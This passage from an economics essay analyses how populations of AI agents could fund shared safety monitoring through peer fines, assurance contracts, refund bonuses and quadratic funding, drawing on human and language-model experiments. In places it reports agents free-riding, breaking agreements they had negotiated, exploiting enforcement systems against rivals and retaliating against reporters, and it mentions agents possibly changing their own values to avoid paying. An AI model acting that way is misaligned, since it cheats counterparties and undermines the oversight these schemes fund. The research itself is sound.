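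The reshuffled groups are closer to an AI market, because the players were strangers who had almost no chance of benefiting if the person they punished behaved better later. They punished anyway, and in both versions the heaviest punishment went to those who gave least. Fehr and Gächter attribute the punishment to anger, which makes the threat of it believable. An AI agent will punish strangers at its own expense only if its training or instructions lead it to.

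People also choose to join groups with sanctions once they have seen sanctions work. In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006), Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach let people choose between a group with sanctions and one without. Most avoided sanctions at first, but the whole population gradually moved to the group with them and cooperated strongly there.

Punishment can raise contributions and still leave the group worse off. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) ran 360 versions of the game with 7,100 participants. In the first wave, punishment raised average contributions from 73 to 80 percent of the endowment but lowered the group's earnings from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is what the group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everyone contributes fully.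 Depending on the rules, punishment cut earnings by as much as 44 percent or raised them by as much as 43 percent. The best predictor of its effect was whether the players could talk to each other.

### Agents that choose their own rules

Piedrahita and colleagues repeated Gürerk and colleagues' experiment, using language models as the players. Seven copies of one model played for 15 rounds. At the start of each round, every agent joined either a group that allowed sanctions or one that did not, and each group had its own pool. The agents could see anonymous records of everyone's actions in the previous five rounds, but they couldn't exchange messages. Their labels changed every round so that no agent could build a reputation. The prompt gave the rules and payoffs but no goal.

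In the table, a free-rider is an agent that gave 5 tokens or fewer in a round. Without fines, each agent would earn 52 tokens per round if everyone contributed fully and 40 if nobody contributed.

| Players | Average contribution | Chose sanctions | Free-riders | Fines per reward | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Gürerk and colleagues) | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | near 0% (final rounds) | 1.66 | – |
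| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
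| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

Llama-3.3-70B contributed about as much as people did, while o1-mini free-rode in more than two thirds of its decisions. The o1 and o3-mini models, which reason at length before answering, contributed less than the four conventional models. One of o1-mini's explanations for its choice was that the group without sanctions could not enforce cooperation, so contributing nothing would earn it the most.

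Fines reduced the agents' earnings. GPT-4o agents gave 5 tokens less than Llama agents but earned more, because they never fined anyone. Llama agents earned 46.8 tokens, but would have earned about 51 with the same contributions if they hadn't paid for fines. The high-effort version of o3-mini earned less than it would have if nobody had contributed or punished, although that figure comes from a single run.

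The threat of fines probably did not cause Llama's generosity. When Piedrahita and colleagues cut the damage from a fine from 3 tokens to 1, Llama still gave 18.8 tokens, and o1-mini's contribution rose slightly to 6.1. These were single runs, and the study had no version without sanctions. The simplest explanation is that some models were more inclined to give than others, and that the more generous ones also tended to join the group with sanctions.

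The researchers ran these models between January and March 2025, and all are now several generations old. Later experiments use different games, so none directly replicates the result, but one contradicts part of it even for the same models. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), GPT-4o and o1-preview did not cooperate at all in a game with punishment, although the pool quadrupled in value, but they cooperated perfectly once they could send messages. Some agents held back from punishing because they expected retaliation.

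### Punishing the wrong agents

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older family of open-weight models, under rules close to Fehr and Gächter's. Four agents played ten rounds, and each could anonymously pay 1 token to deduct 3 from another. The table shows average final-round contributions, out of 20 tokens, alongside published human data.

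| Players | Without punishment | With punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.0 | 15.2 | about +12 |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 |
| 1.5 billion | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 |
| 3 billion | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 |
| 7 billion | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 |
| 14 billion | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 |
| 32 billion | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 |

The agents had less room to improve than people, because they were still contributing 8 to 16 tokens in the last round without punishment. But that doesn't explain why contributions fell at every size.

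The choice of targets may be part of the reason. At 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, agents that contributed more received more punishment. At 0.5 and 3 billion, an agent's contributions made almost no difference to how much it was punished. Only the largest model mainly punished low contributors, as people usually do.

Some people also punish generous contributors, often in revenge for earlier fines. Revenge does not explain the models' behaviour, since agents that had just been punished were hardly more likely to punish in the next round. The 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter models were already targeting high contributors in the first round, before any agent had been punished. Calling the fine a "deduction" or a "fee" made no consistent difference. Teo warns that the targeting pattern changed with model size and wording, and that the software counted unreadable answers as decisions not to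 punish. The evidence that punishment failed to help is stronger than the evidence about which agents the models tended to punish.

Other studies found mixed effects. Punishment lowered contributions in four of the nine models for which Bin Tareaf could make the comparison. *Bias Cascade* (2026) describes a pattern that looks more human, in which agents kept contributing more after some initial punishment, without further fines. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) reports that Claude agents punished sparingly and did somewhat better as a result, while Gemini agents punished too much and lost resources. Whether fines help may therefore depend on which models the principals use.

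The option to punish can do harm even when nobody deserves punishment. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) simulated a market of 18 self-interested DeepSeek-V3 agents and gradually added programs that always cheated. Over 200 rounds, the average honest agent earned 685 points when agents could pay for anonymous fines and 1,209 when they could only communicate. Fines came last of the eight arrangements tested. Ng and Shen blame second-order free-riding, but that can't be the whole explanation, because agents that merely declined to punish should have earned about as much as agents without the option. In the first 50 rounds, before any cheating programs were added, earnings were 189 with fines and 318 without. Each arrangement was run only once, so some of the gap could be due to chance.

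Competition gives agents a reason to misuse fines. An agent that pays 1 credit to take 3 from a rival gains 2 credits relative to that rival, however much the rival contributed. A principal that picks the agent with the highest earnings relative to its competitors would reward this. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, found that misaligned agents exploited simple enforcement systems for competitive advantage without being trained or prompted to. Their improved designs resisted this at a similar or lower cost, so abuse of fines is partly a design problem. Offenders may also retaliate. In the simulated town of *Guardrails Between Agents*, the main offender had instructions to provoke conflict. Sanctions did not change its behaviour, and it went on to attack agents that had reported it.

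### Paying the punishers

One answer to the second-order problem is to punish agents that fail to punish. *In Search of Machine Normativity* describes an experiment in which language-model agents developed such a rule on their own. But when their prompts made them very bold and vengeful, cheating became almost universal in two of ten runs, and agents punished those who had punished cheats. Punishing agents for failing to punish requires some agreement about who has done wrong.

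Agents may also be reluctant to write such rules. In *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026), groups of six GPT-OSS-120B agents proposed and voted on their own rules. In 30 runs across three games, no group proposed that agents pay to punish each other, though some proposed rules such as a 5 percent penalty for low contributors. An automated search for good rules did produce rules with punishment, under which agents in a public goods game were to contribute all 10 of their tokens and fine those that did not.

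These rules scored better than the agents' own when the pool multiplied contributions by 1.5, but the fines may explain little of that result because the rules also ordered everyone to contribute. When the multiplier fell to 0.75, so that every contribution destroyed value, the same rules kept agents contributing and scored worst. A fixed rule to punish non-payers would likewise make agents keep funding a monitor that had stopped working.

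A group can instead pay for enforcement in advance through a common fund, an arrangement called pool punishment. *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* compared such funds with individual fines among volunteers. In some groups, members who contributed to the public good but not to punishment paid the same fine as free-riders. *Solving the second-order free rider problem in a public goods game* (Ozono, Jin and colleagues, 2016) tested a variant in which members could give money to a leader, who could then punish any of them.

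A punishment fund also has to attract its first contributors. In earlier models of very large populations, such funds rarely emerged because too many members left others to pay. Sasaki, Uchida and Chen (2015), in *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods*, showed mathematically that a matching fund could solve this problem if it rewarded those who paid for punishment as well as those who contributed to the public good. In an agent market, someone, perhaps a large company or a charity, would have to provide the matching money.

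### Fines among the 100 agents

Suppose the 100 agents in the running example each pay 30 credits a month for the adjustable service, and one high-stakes agent stops. It saves 30 credits and loses protection worth 0.4 credits, so a fine of 30 credits would deter it. If each credit spent on punishment takes 3 credits from the punished agent, the fine costs the punishers 10 credits.

If the agent starts paying again, each of the other high-stakes agents gains 0.4 credits a month and each low-stakes agent gains 0.2. A high-stakes agent that had paid for the whole fine would need about two years to recover its 10 credits, and a low-stakes agent would need about four. In the seven-agent game, a token spent on a successful fine could bring the punisher 4.6 tokens in the next round. Punishment returns much less to the punisher in a large group because each punisher gets a small share of the benefit.

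The population gains only about 0.15 credits a month from that agent's return, because the service is already almost fully funded. The fine is therefore worthwhile only if it also stops other agents from leaving. If 75 agents have already left, fining them all would cost 750 credits, or 30 for each of the 25 high-stakes agents still paying. If all 75 returned, the restored service would be worth another 55 credits a month to each of those 25, who would recover their 30 credits within a month. But if only one of the 25 paid for fines, its 30 credits could bring back only three agents, and it would need about seven months to break even.

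For the fixed service, fines add little if every agent is pivotal, because an agent that withdraws already loses more than it saves. Fines could be useful if each agent pays 33 credits to create a safety margin, because the threat of a fine slightly above 33 credits would remove the temptation to withdraw.

All these calculations hold only if punishers can collect the fines. In an experiment, the software deducts them automatically, but one company's agent can't normally take credits from another's account. Agents would have to leave deposits in advance or use a different punishment, such as refusing to trade. In Ng and Shen's market, honest agents that could cut ties with bad partners earned 1,352 points, almost twice as much as those that relied on fines. Cutting ties works best against an agent that cheats its trading partners. An agent that trades honestly but does not pay for monitoring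 is still a profitable partner, so refusing to deal with it costs the punisher money too.

Fines can work among anonymous participants. Fehr and Gächter's players did not know each other's names, but each fine reached the right person immediately. Fines stop working if a principal can abandon a punished account and open another for free. Short-lived agents pose a similar problem because an agent that exists for one task has no later round in which to behave better. The fine has to reach its principal, who must notice it and change the next agent's instructions.

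Copies of the same model can make punishment erratic, because they tend to make the same decision. If every copy waits for another to impose the fine, the free-rider goes unpunished. If each of the other 99 agents spends 1 credit to fine it 3, it loses 297 credits for withholding 30. A public record of fines could prevent both outcomes if agents took turns fining the free-rider and stopped once the fines totaled 30 credits, but agents that act quickly would need to agree on that rule beforehand.

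Peer sanctions are most promising for a small group of companies that run agents for years, can see each other's payments and can discuss a shortfall before anyone imposes a fine. In a large open market, peer sanctions alone are unlikely to fund monitoring, because most agents would gain too little from enforcement to pay for it, and some would fine competitors who had paid their share.

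## Assurance contracts and refund bonuses

An assurance contract collects money in advance and returns it if too few agents pay, whereas peer sanctions punish an agent after it fails to pay, and somebody then has to collect the fine. Assurance contracts work best in small groups where the organiser knows roughly what the service is worth to each agent. In a large population, each agent can reasonably hope that the others will reach the target without its contribution.

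### How the contract works

The organiser of the fixed service, which costs 3,000 credits, announces a price, a minimum number of signatures and a deadline. An agent signs by putting its payment in escrow, where a third party or a program holds it until the deadline. If enough agents have signed by then, the organiser collects the payments and provides the service to everyone, including agents that refused. Otherwise, signers get their payments back.

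A promise to pay later would be weaker than a deposit. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) found that language-model agents broke agreements they had negotiated when doing so benefited them.

Refunds make signing much less risky. If the service needs all 100 payments and each of the other 99 agents is 99 percent likely to pay, an agent that pays 30 credits loses about 4 on average without refunds. With refunds, it gains about 15 on average, because it has a 37 percent chance of gaining 40 credits and otherwise loses nothing.

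Besides fearing that their money will be wasted, people may decline to pay because they gain more if others pay instead. *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) illustrates this with a town that needs a dike to stop a flood. A resident who works on the dike alone loses 100, because the river still floods the town. If everyone works, each gains 900, but a resident who stays at home while the others build it gains 950. A promise to start only if enough people turn up removes the risk of losing 100, but a resident can still gain the extra 50 by staying at home.

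Refunds alone may not change people's behaviour much. *No Refund, No Problem* (Jacobson and Spraggon, 2025) found that automatic refunds raised average contributions only slightly in an experiment with a public good that had a funding threshold.

### When every agent must sign

The organiser can remove the temptation to free-ride by requiring all 100 signatures, because a single refusal then cancels the contract. An agent that signs gains 40 credits if the other 99 sign and loses nothing if any of them refuses, so everyone signing is a Nash equilibrium.

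There are many other equilibria. If two agents refuse, neither can make the contract succeed by signing alone, so neither has a reason to sign. Tabarrok calculates that a contract with 25 agents has over 33 million equilibria, and only one of them pays for the public good. If signing takes even a little effort, only two equilibria remain, one where everyone signs and one where nobody does. An agent that expects someone else to refuse then has a reason to refuse too.

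The contract also fails if a single agent does not sign, which might happen because the agent is offline, misreads the terms or works for a principal who does not want the service. If each agent independently signs with a probability of 99 percent, the contract succeeds 37 percent of the time with 100 agents and 0.004 percent of the time with 1,000. For an even chance of success with 1,000 agents, each would have to sign with a probability of 99.93 percent.

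Shared mistakes do less damage to an assurance contract than independent ones. If 100 copies of one model always make the same choice, and they sign 99 percent of the time, the contract also succeeds 99 percent of the time. A market with many different models lacks this protection because some models may refuse when others sign.

### Allowing some refusals

An obvious remedy is to require fewer signatures. *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, models what happens when agents know that the contract can succeed without them.

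In the model, N agents decide at the same time whether to sign a contract, which takes effect if at least a fraction q of them sign. Each signer then pays 1 unit. The public good receives qN units, and any excess is wasted. Each agent values a unit of spending on the good at m units, so a successful contract is worth mqN to an agent that refused and mqN − 1 to one that signed.

With q at 90 percent, everyone signing is no longer an equilibrium, because any single agent could withdraw and still get the good. Forethought instead looks for a probability of signing that makes each agent indifferent between signing and refusing. Let X be the number of other agents that sign. If X is exactly qN − 1, the agent is pivotal and gains mqN − 1 by signing. If X is qN or more, it pays 1 unit for something it would have had anyway. If X is lower, the contract fails either way. The agent is indifferent when

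Pr[X = qN − 1] × (mqN − 1) = Pr[X ≥ qN]

The left side is the expected gain from being pivotal, and the right side is the expected cost of paying needlessly.

Forethought's example has 1,000 agents that each value a unit of spending at 1 percent of its cost. If 900 sign and pay one unit each, every agent gets a benefit of 9 units, so a pivotal signer gains 8. The equation becomes 8 × Pr[X = 899] = Pr[X ≥ 900]. Solving it, each agent signs with a probability of about 89.5 percent, and the contract succeeds only about a third of the time, even though its success would benefit every agent.

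The same rule works even less well for the fixed service. With 90 signatures required, each signer pays 33.3 credits for a service worth 70, only 2.1 times the price. Each agent then signs with 84 percent probability, and the contract succeeds 6 percent of the time.

A smaller margin works much better. The table applies Forethought's reasoning to the fixed service and assumes that agents that want to sign fail to do so 1 percent of the time.

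| Signatures required | Price for each signer | Chance that an agent signs | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30.0 | 99% | 37% |
| 99 | 30.3 | 99% | 74% |
| 98 | 30.6 | 97.8% | 61% |
| 95 | 31.6 | 92.8% | 26% |
| 90 | 33.3 | 84.0% | 6% |

Allowing one refusal doubles the chance of success, because the contract can survive one mistake and each agent is still likely enough to be pivotal that it wants to sign. If the contract allows two or more refusals, some agents refuse on purpose.

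In other equilibria, exactly 90 agents sign and the other 10 refuse. No signer can withdraw without ending the service, and nobody else has a reason to join. But there are about 17 trillion ways to choose the 10, and every agent would like to be among them. If the agents could communicate, they could draw lots for the exemptions. The remaining 90 would then all have to sign, so a single mistake would again make the contract fail.

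### Why large populations struggle

The chance of success in Forethought's model follows a simple rule when the population is large. The number of signers then roughly follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ = √(q(1 − q)N). Let z be the number of standard deviations by which the threshold exceeds the expected number of signers. The chance of reaching the threshold is about 1 − Φ(z), the area of the curve beyond z, and the chance of being pivotal is about φ(z)/σ, where φ(z) is the curve's height at that point. Putting these into the equation gives

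(1 − Φ(z)) / φ(z) ≈ (mqN − 1)/σ ≈ m√N × √(q/(1 − q))

At a 90 percent threshold the last factor is 3, so the chance of success depends only on m√N, the benefit of one unit of spending times the square root of the population. As the population grows, the total benefit rises in proportion to N, but each agent's chance of being pivotal falls in proportion to 1/√N.

| Population | Value of a unit of spending to each agent (m) | m√N | Chance of success |
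|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.1% of its cost | 10 | 99% |
| 100 million | 0.01% | 1 | 81% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.32 | 33% |
| 100 million | 0.001% | 0.1 | 0.1% |

Forethought gives 0.001 percent as the chance of success in the last case, but its equation gives about 0.1 percent. With 100 million agents, σ is 3,000. Success is worth 900 units to each agent, so the middle expression is 899/3,000, or about 0.3. The threshold is then 3.06 standard deviations above the expected number of signers, and about 0.11 percent of a bell curve lies beyond that point. The corrected chance is about a hundred times higher, but the essay's conclusion holds because a contract that offers each signer $900 of benefit for $1 still fails about 999 times in 1,000.

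Whether a larger population helps depends on how the cost of the service changes with population size. A public database of known attacks might cost about the same for 1,000 agents as for 100, so m would stay constant and a larger population would improve the odds. Auditing every agent, however, costs more as the population grows. If the service cost 30,000 credits for 1,000 agents and were still worth 70 to each, a contract with a 90 percent threshold would succeed less than once in a billion attempts.

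The model covers a single decision by strangers who cannot communicate. Forethought spent less time on multi-round contracts but says some might work. It still favours taxation, partly because of a theorem that certain voluntary schemes cannot guarantee that everyone joins, and partly because agents might change their own values to avoid being asked to pay.

### Paying signers when the contract fails

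Tabarrok's solution is to pay signers a refund bonus if the contract fails. Let S be the price, F the bonus, V the value of the service to each agent and K the number of signatures required. An agent's payoffs are as follows.

| | At least K agents sign | Fewer than K sign |
|---|---|---|
| The agent signs | V − S | F |
| The agent refuses | V | 0 |

Suppose the fixed service needs all 100 signatures, and the organiser offers a bonus of 1 credit. If the other 99 agents sign, signing earns 40 credits and refusing earns nothing. If any of them refuses, signing earns 1 credit and refusing still earns nothing. Signing is now a dominant strategy, the best choice whatever the others do, so economists call this a dominant assurance contract. If every agent signs, the organiser never pays the bonus. Deposit insurance can work the same way, because savers who trust it have no reason to start a bank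 run.

The bonus doesn't protect the contract from mistakes. If each agent has a 1 percent chance of failing to sign, the contract fails 63 percent of the time, and the organiser then owes about 98 credits in bonuses. The organiser could recover this money by charging 31.7 credits instead of 30.

Tabarrok expects an entrepreneur to fund the bonus from the profit on successful contracts. A monopolist could charge just under 70 credits for the fixed service and earn almost 4,000 in profit. Competition between organisers would push the price down towards 30, leaving less to cover the bonuses. An organiser not seeking a profit would need a sponsor to fund them.

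In 2014, Zubrickas proposed a version in which agents choose how much to pledge. If the campaign fails, the signers share a fixed bonus budget B in proportion to their pledges. Chandra, Gujar and Narahari (2016), in *Referral-Embedded Provision Point Mechanisms for Crowdfunding of Public Projects*, restate the result. While the total is below the target H, an agent can increase its share of the bonus by pledging more, so the campaign does not settle on failure. Once the total reaches H, an agent that values the service at V and pledged x could cut its pledge slightly, make the campaign fail and collect about xB/H. It has no reason to do so if V − x is at least xB/H, which means

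x ≤ V × H/(H + B)

The bonus therefore limits how unevenly the agents can split the cost. Without a bonus, as few as 43 agents could pay for the whole fixed service. With a bonus budget of 600 credits, no agent would pay more than 58.3 credits, so at least 52 must contribute. With a budget of 4,000, the most any agent would pay is 30 credits, and the only equilibrium is an equal split. With a larger budget, there is no equilibrium, because some agents would rather make the campaign fail and take the bonus. The organiser therefore needs a good estimate of the service's total value before it sets the budget.

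A bonus makes success much more likely when the contract allows some refusals. With 90 of 100 signatures required, a bonus of 20 percent of the price raises the chance of success from 6 to 35 percent. The contract still fails most of the time, so the organiser, who pays the bonus, loses about 356 credits per attempt on average.

Forethought expects bonuses to change incentives only slightly, because a sponsor who could afford a large bonus could spend the money on the public good directly. In this example the bonus changes the outcome a great deal, but a direct gift does almost as well. If a sponsor promised 1,000 credits towards the service on condition that 90 agents covered the rest, the contract would succeed 34 percent of the time and cost the sponsor about 325 credits on average. The bonus's one advantage over the gift is that it rules out the equilibrium in which nobody signs, since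 a lone signer would collect the bonus.

In larger populations the sponsor carries more of the cost. With 1,000 agents and a service that costs 30,000 credits, the same 20 percent bonus produces a 21 percent chance of success, and the agents' payments, net of bonuses, cover only about 28 percent of the expected cost. In a very large population an agent is almost never pivotal, so it signs only if the bonuses it expects make up for the payments it expects. If P is the chance of success, this means

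P × S = (1 − P) × F

With a bonus of one-fifth of the price, P, the probability that the service is funded, is one-sixth. On average, the agents then receive as much in bonuses as they pay for the service. The sponsor could achieve the same result by rolling a die and paying for the entire service whenever it landed on six.

Bonuses can also attract agents that do not want the service. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The economics of the asteroid deflection problem* predicted that some people would pledge only for the bonus and might try to sabotage the contract. With a 20 percent bonus, an agent that does not value the service expects to profit from signing if it thinks the chance of success is below one in six. If enough such agents sign, they may fund the service by accident. A contract that needs every signature is easier to exploit, because a principal with two agents can have one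 sign and the other refuse, and collect the bonus every time.

### When some agents may value the service at nothing

So far, we have assumed that the organiser knows what the service is worth to each agent. In 1954, Samuelson argued that people have a selfish reason to understate what a public good is worth to them, and concluded that no decentralised system of prices could fund public goods efficiently. In *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* on Marginal Revolution, Tabarrok presents refund bonuses as a challenge to that conclusion. The challenge is much weaker when the organiser cannot rule out that an agent values the good at nothing.

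Tabarrok's 1998 paper models this case too. Each agent knows its own value, while the organiser knows only how values are distributed. Agents whose value is above some cutoff V* sign, and the others refuse. If the service costs C, the organiser's expected profit is

V* × K × Pr[exactly K agents sign] − C × Pr[at least K agents sign]

All the revenue comes from the chance that exactly K agents sign. In that case, every signer is pivotal and has to pay to get the service, as it would for a private good. If more than K sign, each of them could have refused without losing anything.

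Suppose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the service costs nothing to produce. The organiser then does best with a threshold of about half the agents and a cutoff of 1/2, and the contract succeeds about half the time. Tabarrok writes that the profit is proportional to N/2. This leaves out the fact that exactly half the agents become less likely to sign as the population grows. That probability is about √(2/(πN)), so the expected profit is

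1/2 × N/2 × √(2/(πN)) ≈ 0.2√N

With 100 agents, the organiser can expect to raise 2 units from a service worth 50 in total. With 10,000 agents, it can expect 20 units from a service worth 5,000. The share of the value it can collect falls from 4 percent to 0.4 percent.

If the 100 agents' values were spread evenly between 0 and 140 credits, the average would still be 70, but the agents could not fund the fixed service. A contract that needed 50 signatures would raise about 280 credits on average after bonuses, against an expected cost of over 1,500.

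A larger bonus can't solve this, because the bonus and the price affect expected profit only through the cutoff V*, and many combinations of the two produce the same cutoff. With 101 agents, Tabarrok's equations give the same expected profit for a price of 0.07 and no bonus as for a price of 0.50 and a bonus of 0.50. The bonus stops agents from refusing merely because they expect others to refuse, but it does not increase the amount the organiser can raise.

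Revenue increases when the organiser has better information about how much agents value the service. If it knows that every agent values the service at 30 credits or more, it can charge each of them almost 30, and revenue grows in proportion to the population. Even without a guaranteed minimum, the organiser can raise more if values are close together. With 100 agents whose values follow a bell curve around 1/2 with a standard deviation of 1/12, a contract that requires every signature can succeed 90 percent of the time and raise about 22 units, compared with 2 when values are spread evenly. An organiser might know this much if it sells to similar companies with similar risks, but probably not if it sells to anonymous agents.

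The problem also disappears if the organiser can withhold the service from agents that refuse to sign. Those agents then get nothing whether or not the threshold is met, so signing is a dominant strategy wherever the threshold is set.

### Experiments with people

In the laboratory, refund bonuses have helped small groups of people fund worthwhile projects. In *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021) put students in groups of ten and gave each a private value for a project, drawn at random between 20 and 100. The target was 300, half the average total value, and every project was worth funding. The students had two minutes to pledge as often as they liked, and everyone could see the running total. They could not withdraw a pledge, but they got their money back if the campaign failed. In some campaigns, they were also paid a bonus on failure,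 equal to 20 percent of either all their pledges or only those they made in the first minute.

| | No bonus | Bonus for any pledge | Bonus for early pledges only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful campaigns | 43.5% | 60.5% | 67.0% |
| Average total after one minute | 164 | 165 | 234 |
| Average shortfall in failed campaigns | 86.2 | 29.0 | 49.8 |
| Average bonuses paid per campaign | – | 21.4 | 12.8 |

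Both bonuses raised the success rate, though the difference between the two could be due to chance. In failed campaigns, 22 percent of the students pledged nothing when there was no bonus, compared with 8 percent when there was one.

The effect may be smaller when a campaign has no rivals. Each group could choose between two projects at once, and the project without a bonus always ran beside one with a bonus, so some of the gap may reflect money that students moved from one to the other. Cason and colleagues adjusted for the type of competing project, but they had no campaigns in which neither project offered a bonus.

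An organiser could cover the cost of early bonuses by setting the target above what the project costs. If a project with a target of 300 cost 250, the organiser would have made an average of 31.8 per campaign with early bonuses, 25.4 with no bonuses and 17.0 with bonuses for any pledge. The difference between early bonuses and no bonuses is within the margin of error, so early bonuses roughly paid for themselves, but bonuses for any pledge did not.

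The bonus for any pledge was expensive partly because students waited to pledge. Most campaigns reached a point where one student could profitably have paid the whole remaining shortfall. With a bonus for any pledge, they reached it at a median of 110 seconds out of 120, which left little time to work out who would pay. With early bonuses, the median was 58 seconds.

If the refund bonus doesn't depend on when an agent pledges, each agent does best to watch the total and wait until the deadline to act. Damle, Moti and colleagues (2018) call this a race condition in *Designing Refund Bonus Schemes for Provision Point Mechanism in Civic Crowdfunding*. They show that a bonus can avoid it by rising with the pledge's size and falling with time, and they propose formulas simple enough to run cheaply as blockchain programs. The problem could be worse for AI agents than for students, because software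 can wait until the last few milliseconds.

A refund bonus cannot motivate agents that never hear of the campaign. Chandra and colleagues cite a success rate of 44 percent for projects on civic crowdfunding sites and suggest that some fail because potential contributors don't know about them. They propose an extra bonus for recruiting other contributors. As with the refund bonus, the sponsor would pay it only if the campaign failed.

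Every project in the 2021 experiment was worth funding, so the results do not show whether bonuses help people avoid bad ones. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2024), in *Signaling Quality*, tested this with investments of uncertain quality. Organisers of weak projects expect to fail more often, so offering a bonus costs them more. In the experiment, these organisers offered bonuses less than half as often as organisers of good projects, and investors invested in projects with bonuses at more than three times the rate of those without. An organiser selling a useless fraud monitor might be deterred in the same way if some agents could tell that the monitor was useless. If the organiser could fool every agent, it would reach its target and never pay a bonus.

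Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* summarises a 2026 experiment that tested a case closer to a contract that allows refusals. Several owners had to agree to sell their assets before a project could go ahead, but an owner who held out could earn more than those who sold. By the second half of the sessions, a refund bonus had increased sales by 35 percent, and groups reached the threshold nearly twice as often as without it.

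### Experiments with AI agents

No published experiment appears to have tested AI agents with refund bonuses, or with assurance contracts for a good that non-contributors also enjoy. The threshold games given to language models usually have no refunds. In one from *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, for example, ten agents contribute towards a hidden target of 800 tokens and never get their contributions back.

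The closest test is in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026). Fifteen copies of a model could each pledge one unit to a project that needed 14 to launch. They had nine rounds in which to pledge, wait or withdraw, and got their money back if the project did not launch. Across five campaigns with each of seven models, 77 percent of the projects launched.

The success rate rose to 97 percent when the founder, played by another copy of the model, could pay backers for binding pledges. Unlike refund bonuses, which backers receive if a project fails, these payments were made only if the project launched. Five of the seven extra launches came from Claude Sonnet, whose groups launched none of their five projects without the payments and all five with them. Letting backers form their own coalitions raised the overall rate to 86 percent without any payments, but didn't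 help Claude Sonnet.

Fu and colleagues' agents had less reason to free-ride than the buyers of a safety service would, because the project rewarded its backers. *CoopEval* (2026) tested contracts in games where agents gain by exploiting each other. Its agents proposed and voted on side payments, and Fu and colleagues report that such contracts were among the most effective ways to sustain cooperation between capable models. These contracts changed the payoffs of a game that everyone was already playing, whereas an assurance contract has to raise money from agents that can ignore it.

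Assurance contracts could help when AI agents fail to complete a series of payments. In the experiments by Huynh and colleagues, many groups missed their target because a Qwen3-235B agent skipped the last of its ten payments. A contract that takes each agent's full share as a single deposit would prevent such missed payments, although an agent could still refuse to sign.

The best threshold depends on whether agents weigh their chance of being pivotal before they sign. Agents that do would fund the fixed service 6 percent of the time if it needed 90 signatures and 74 percent of the time if it needed 99. But many of the models in Huynh and colleagues' games paid their share whether or not it was worthwhile. If each agent signed by default 95 percent of the time, the contract would succeed 99 percent of the time with a threshold of 90 and only 4 percent with a threshold of 99. An organiser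 would therefore need to know how the agents decide before writing the contract, and a principal could change how its agent decides with a single instruction.

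## Quadratic funding

In a large population, one signature on an assurance contract rarely decides the outcome, so most agents have little reason to sign. Quadratic funding gives each agent a reason to pay at least a little, because a separate pool of money, called the match, multiplies whatever they give. In theory, this leads selfish agents to fund the efficient amount of a public good. But somebody has to provide the match, which would have to cover about 99 percent of the cost in the example of 100 agents.

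### The rule

Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, designed the rule for sponsors who want to support public goods but don't know which ones people value. A project that receives contributions c₁ to cₙ ends up with total funding of

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

The match is the difference between F and the contributions. If one agent gives 16 credits, the project gets 16 and there is no match. If 16 agents give 1 credit each, the project gets 256 credits, and 240 of them come from the match. If the same 16 agents divide evenly between two rival projects, each project gets only 64, so the agents have a reason to agree on one.

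### Why selfish agents give the right amounts

Write S for the sum of the square roots, so that F = S². Agent i gets a benefit of Vᵢ(F) from the service and pays cᵢ. When it gives slightly more, each extra credit raises total funding by S/√cᵢ credits. The agent keeps adding money until the last credit brings it exactly one credit of benefit:

Vᵢ′(F) × S/√cᵢ = 1, which means Vᵢ′(F) = √cᵢ/S

The right-hand side is the agent's share of S. These shares add up to 1 across all the agents, so

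V₁′(F) + V₂′(F) + … + Vₙ′(F) = 1

This is the Samuelson condition for a service whose units cost 1 credit each. An agent that supplies 1 percent of S gets 100 credits' worth of service for one more credit, so it pays 1 percent of the price of any increase. Any agent that values the service at all gains by giving something, because a tiny first contribution draws a match many times its size.

Powers other than 2 don't work as well. Buterin and colleagues show that cubing the sum of cube roots would overfund projects, while a power between 1 and 2 would underfund those with many small backers.

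With the adjustable service, where G credits of spending are worth aᵢ ln G to agent i, that agent's best contribution is aᵢ²/F. Total funding F comes to 3,000 credits, the efficient amount. Each agent with a = 20 gives 0.13 credits and each agent with a = 40 gives 0.53. Their contributions total about 33 credits, and the match supplies the other 2,967. With 1,000 agents in the same proportions, contributions would still total about 33 credits, but the match would have to supply almost 30,000.

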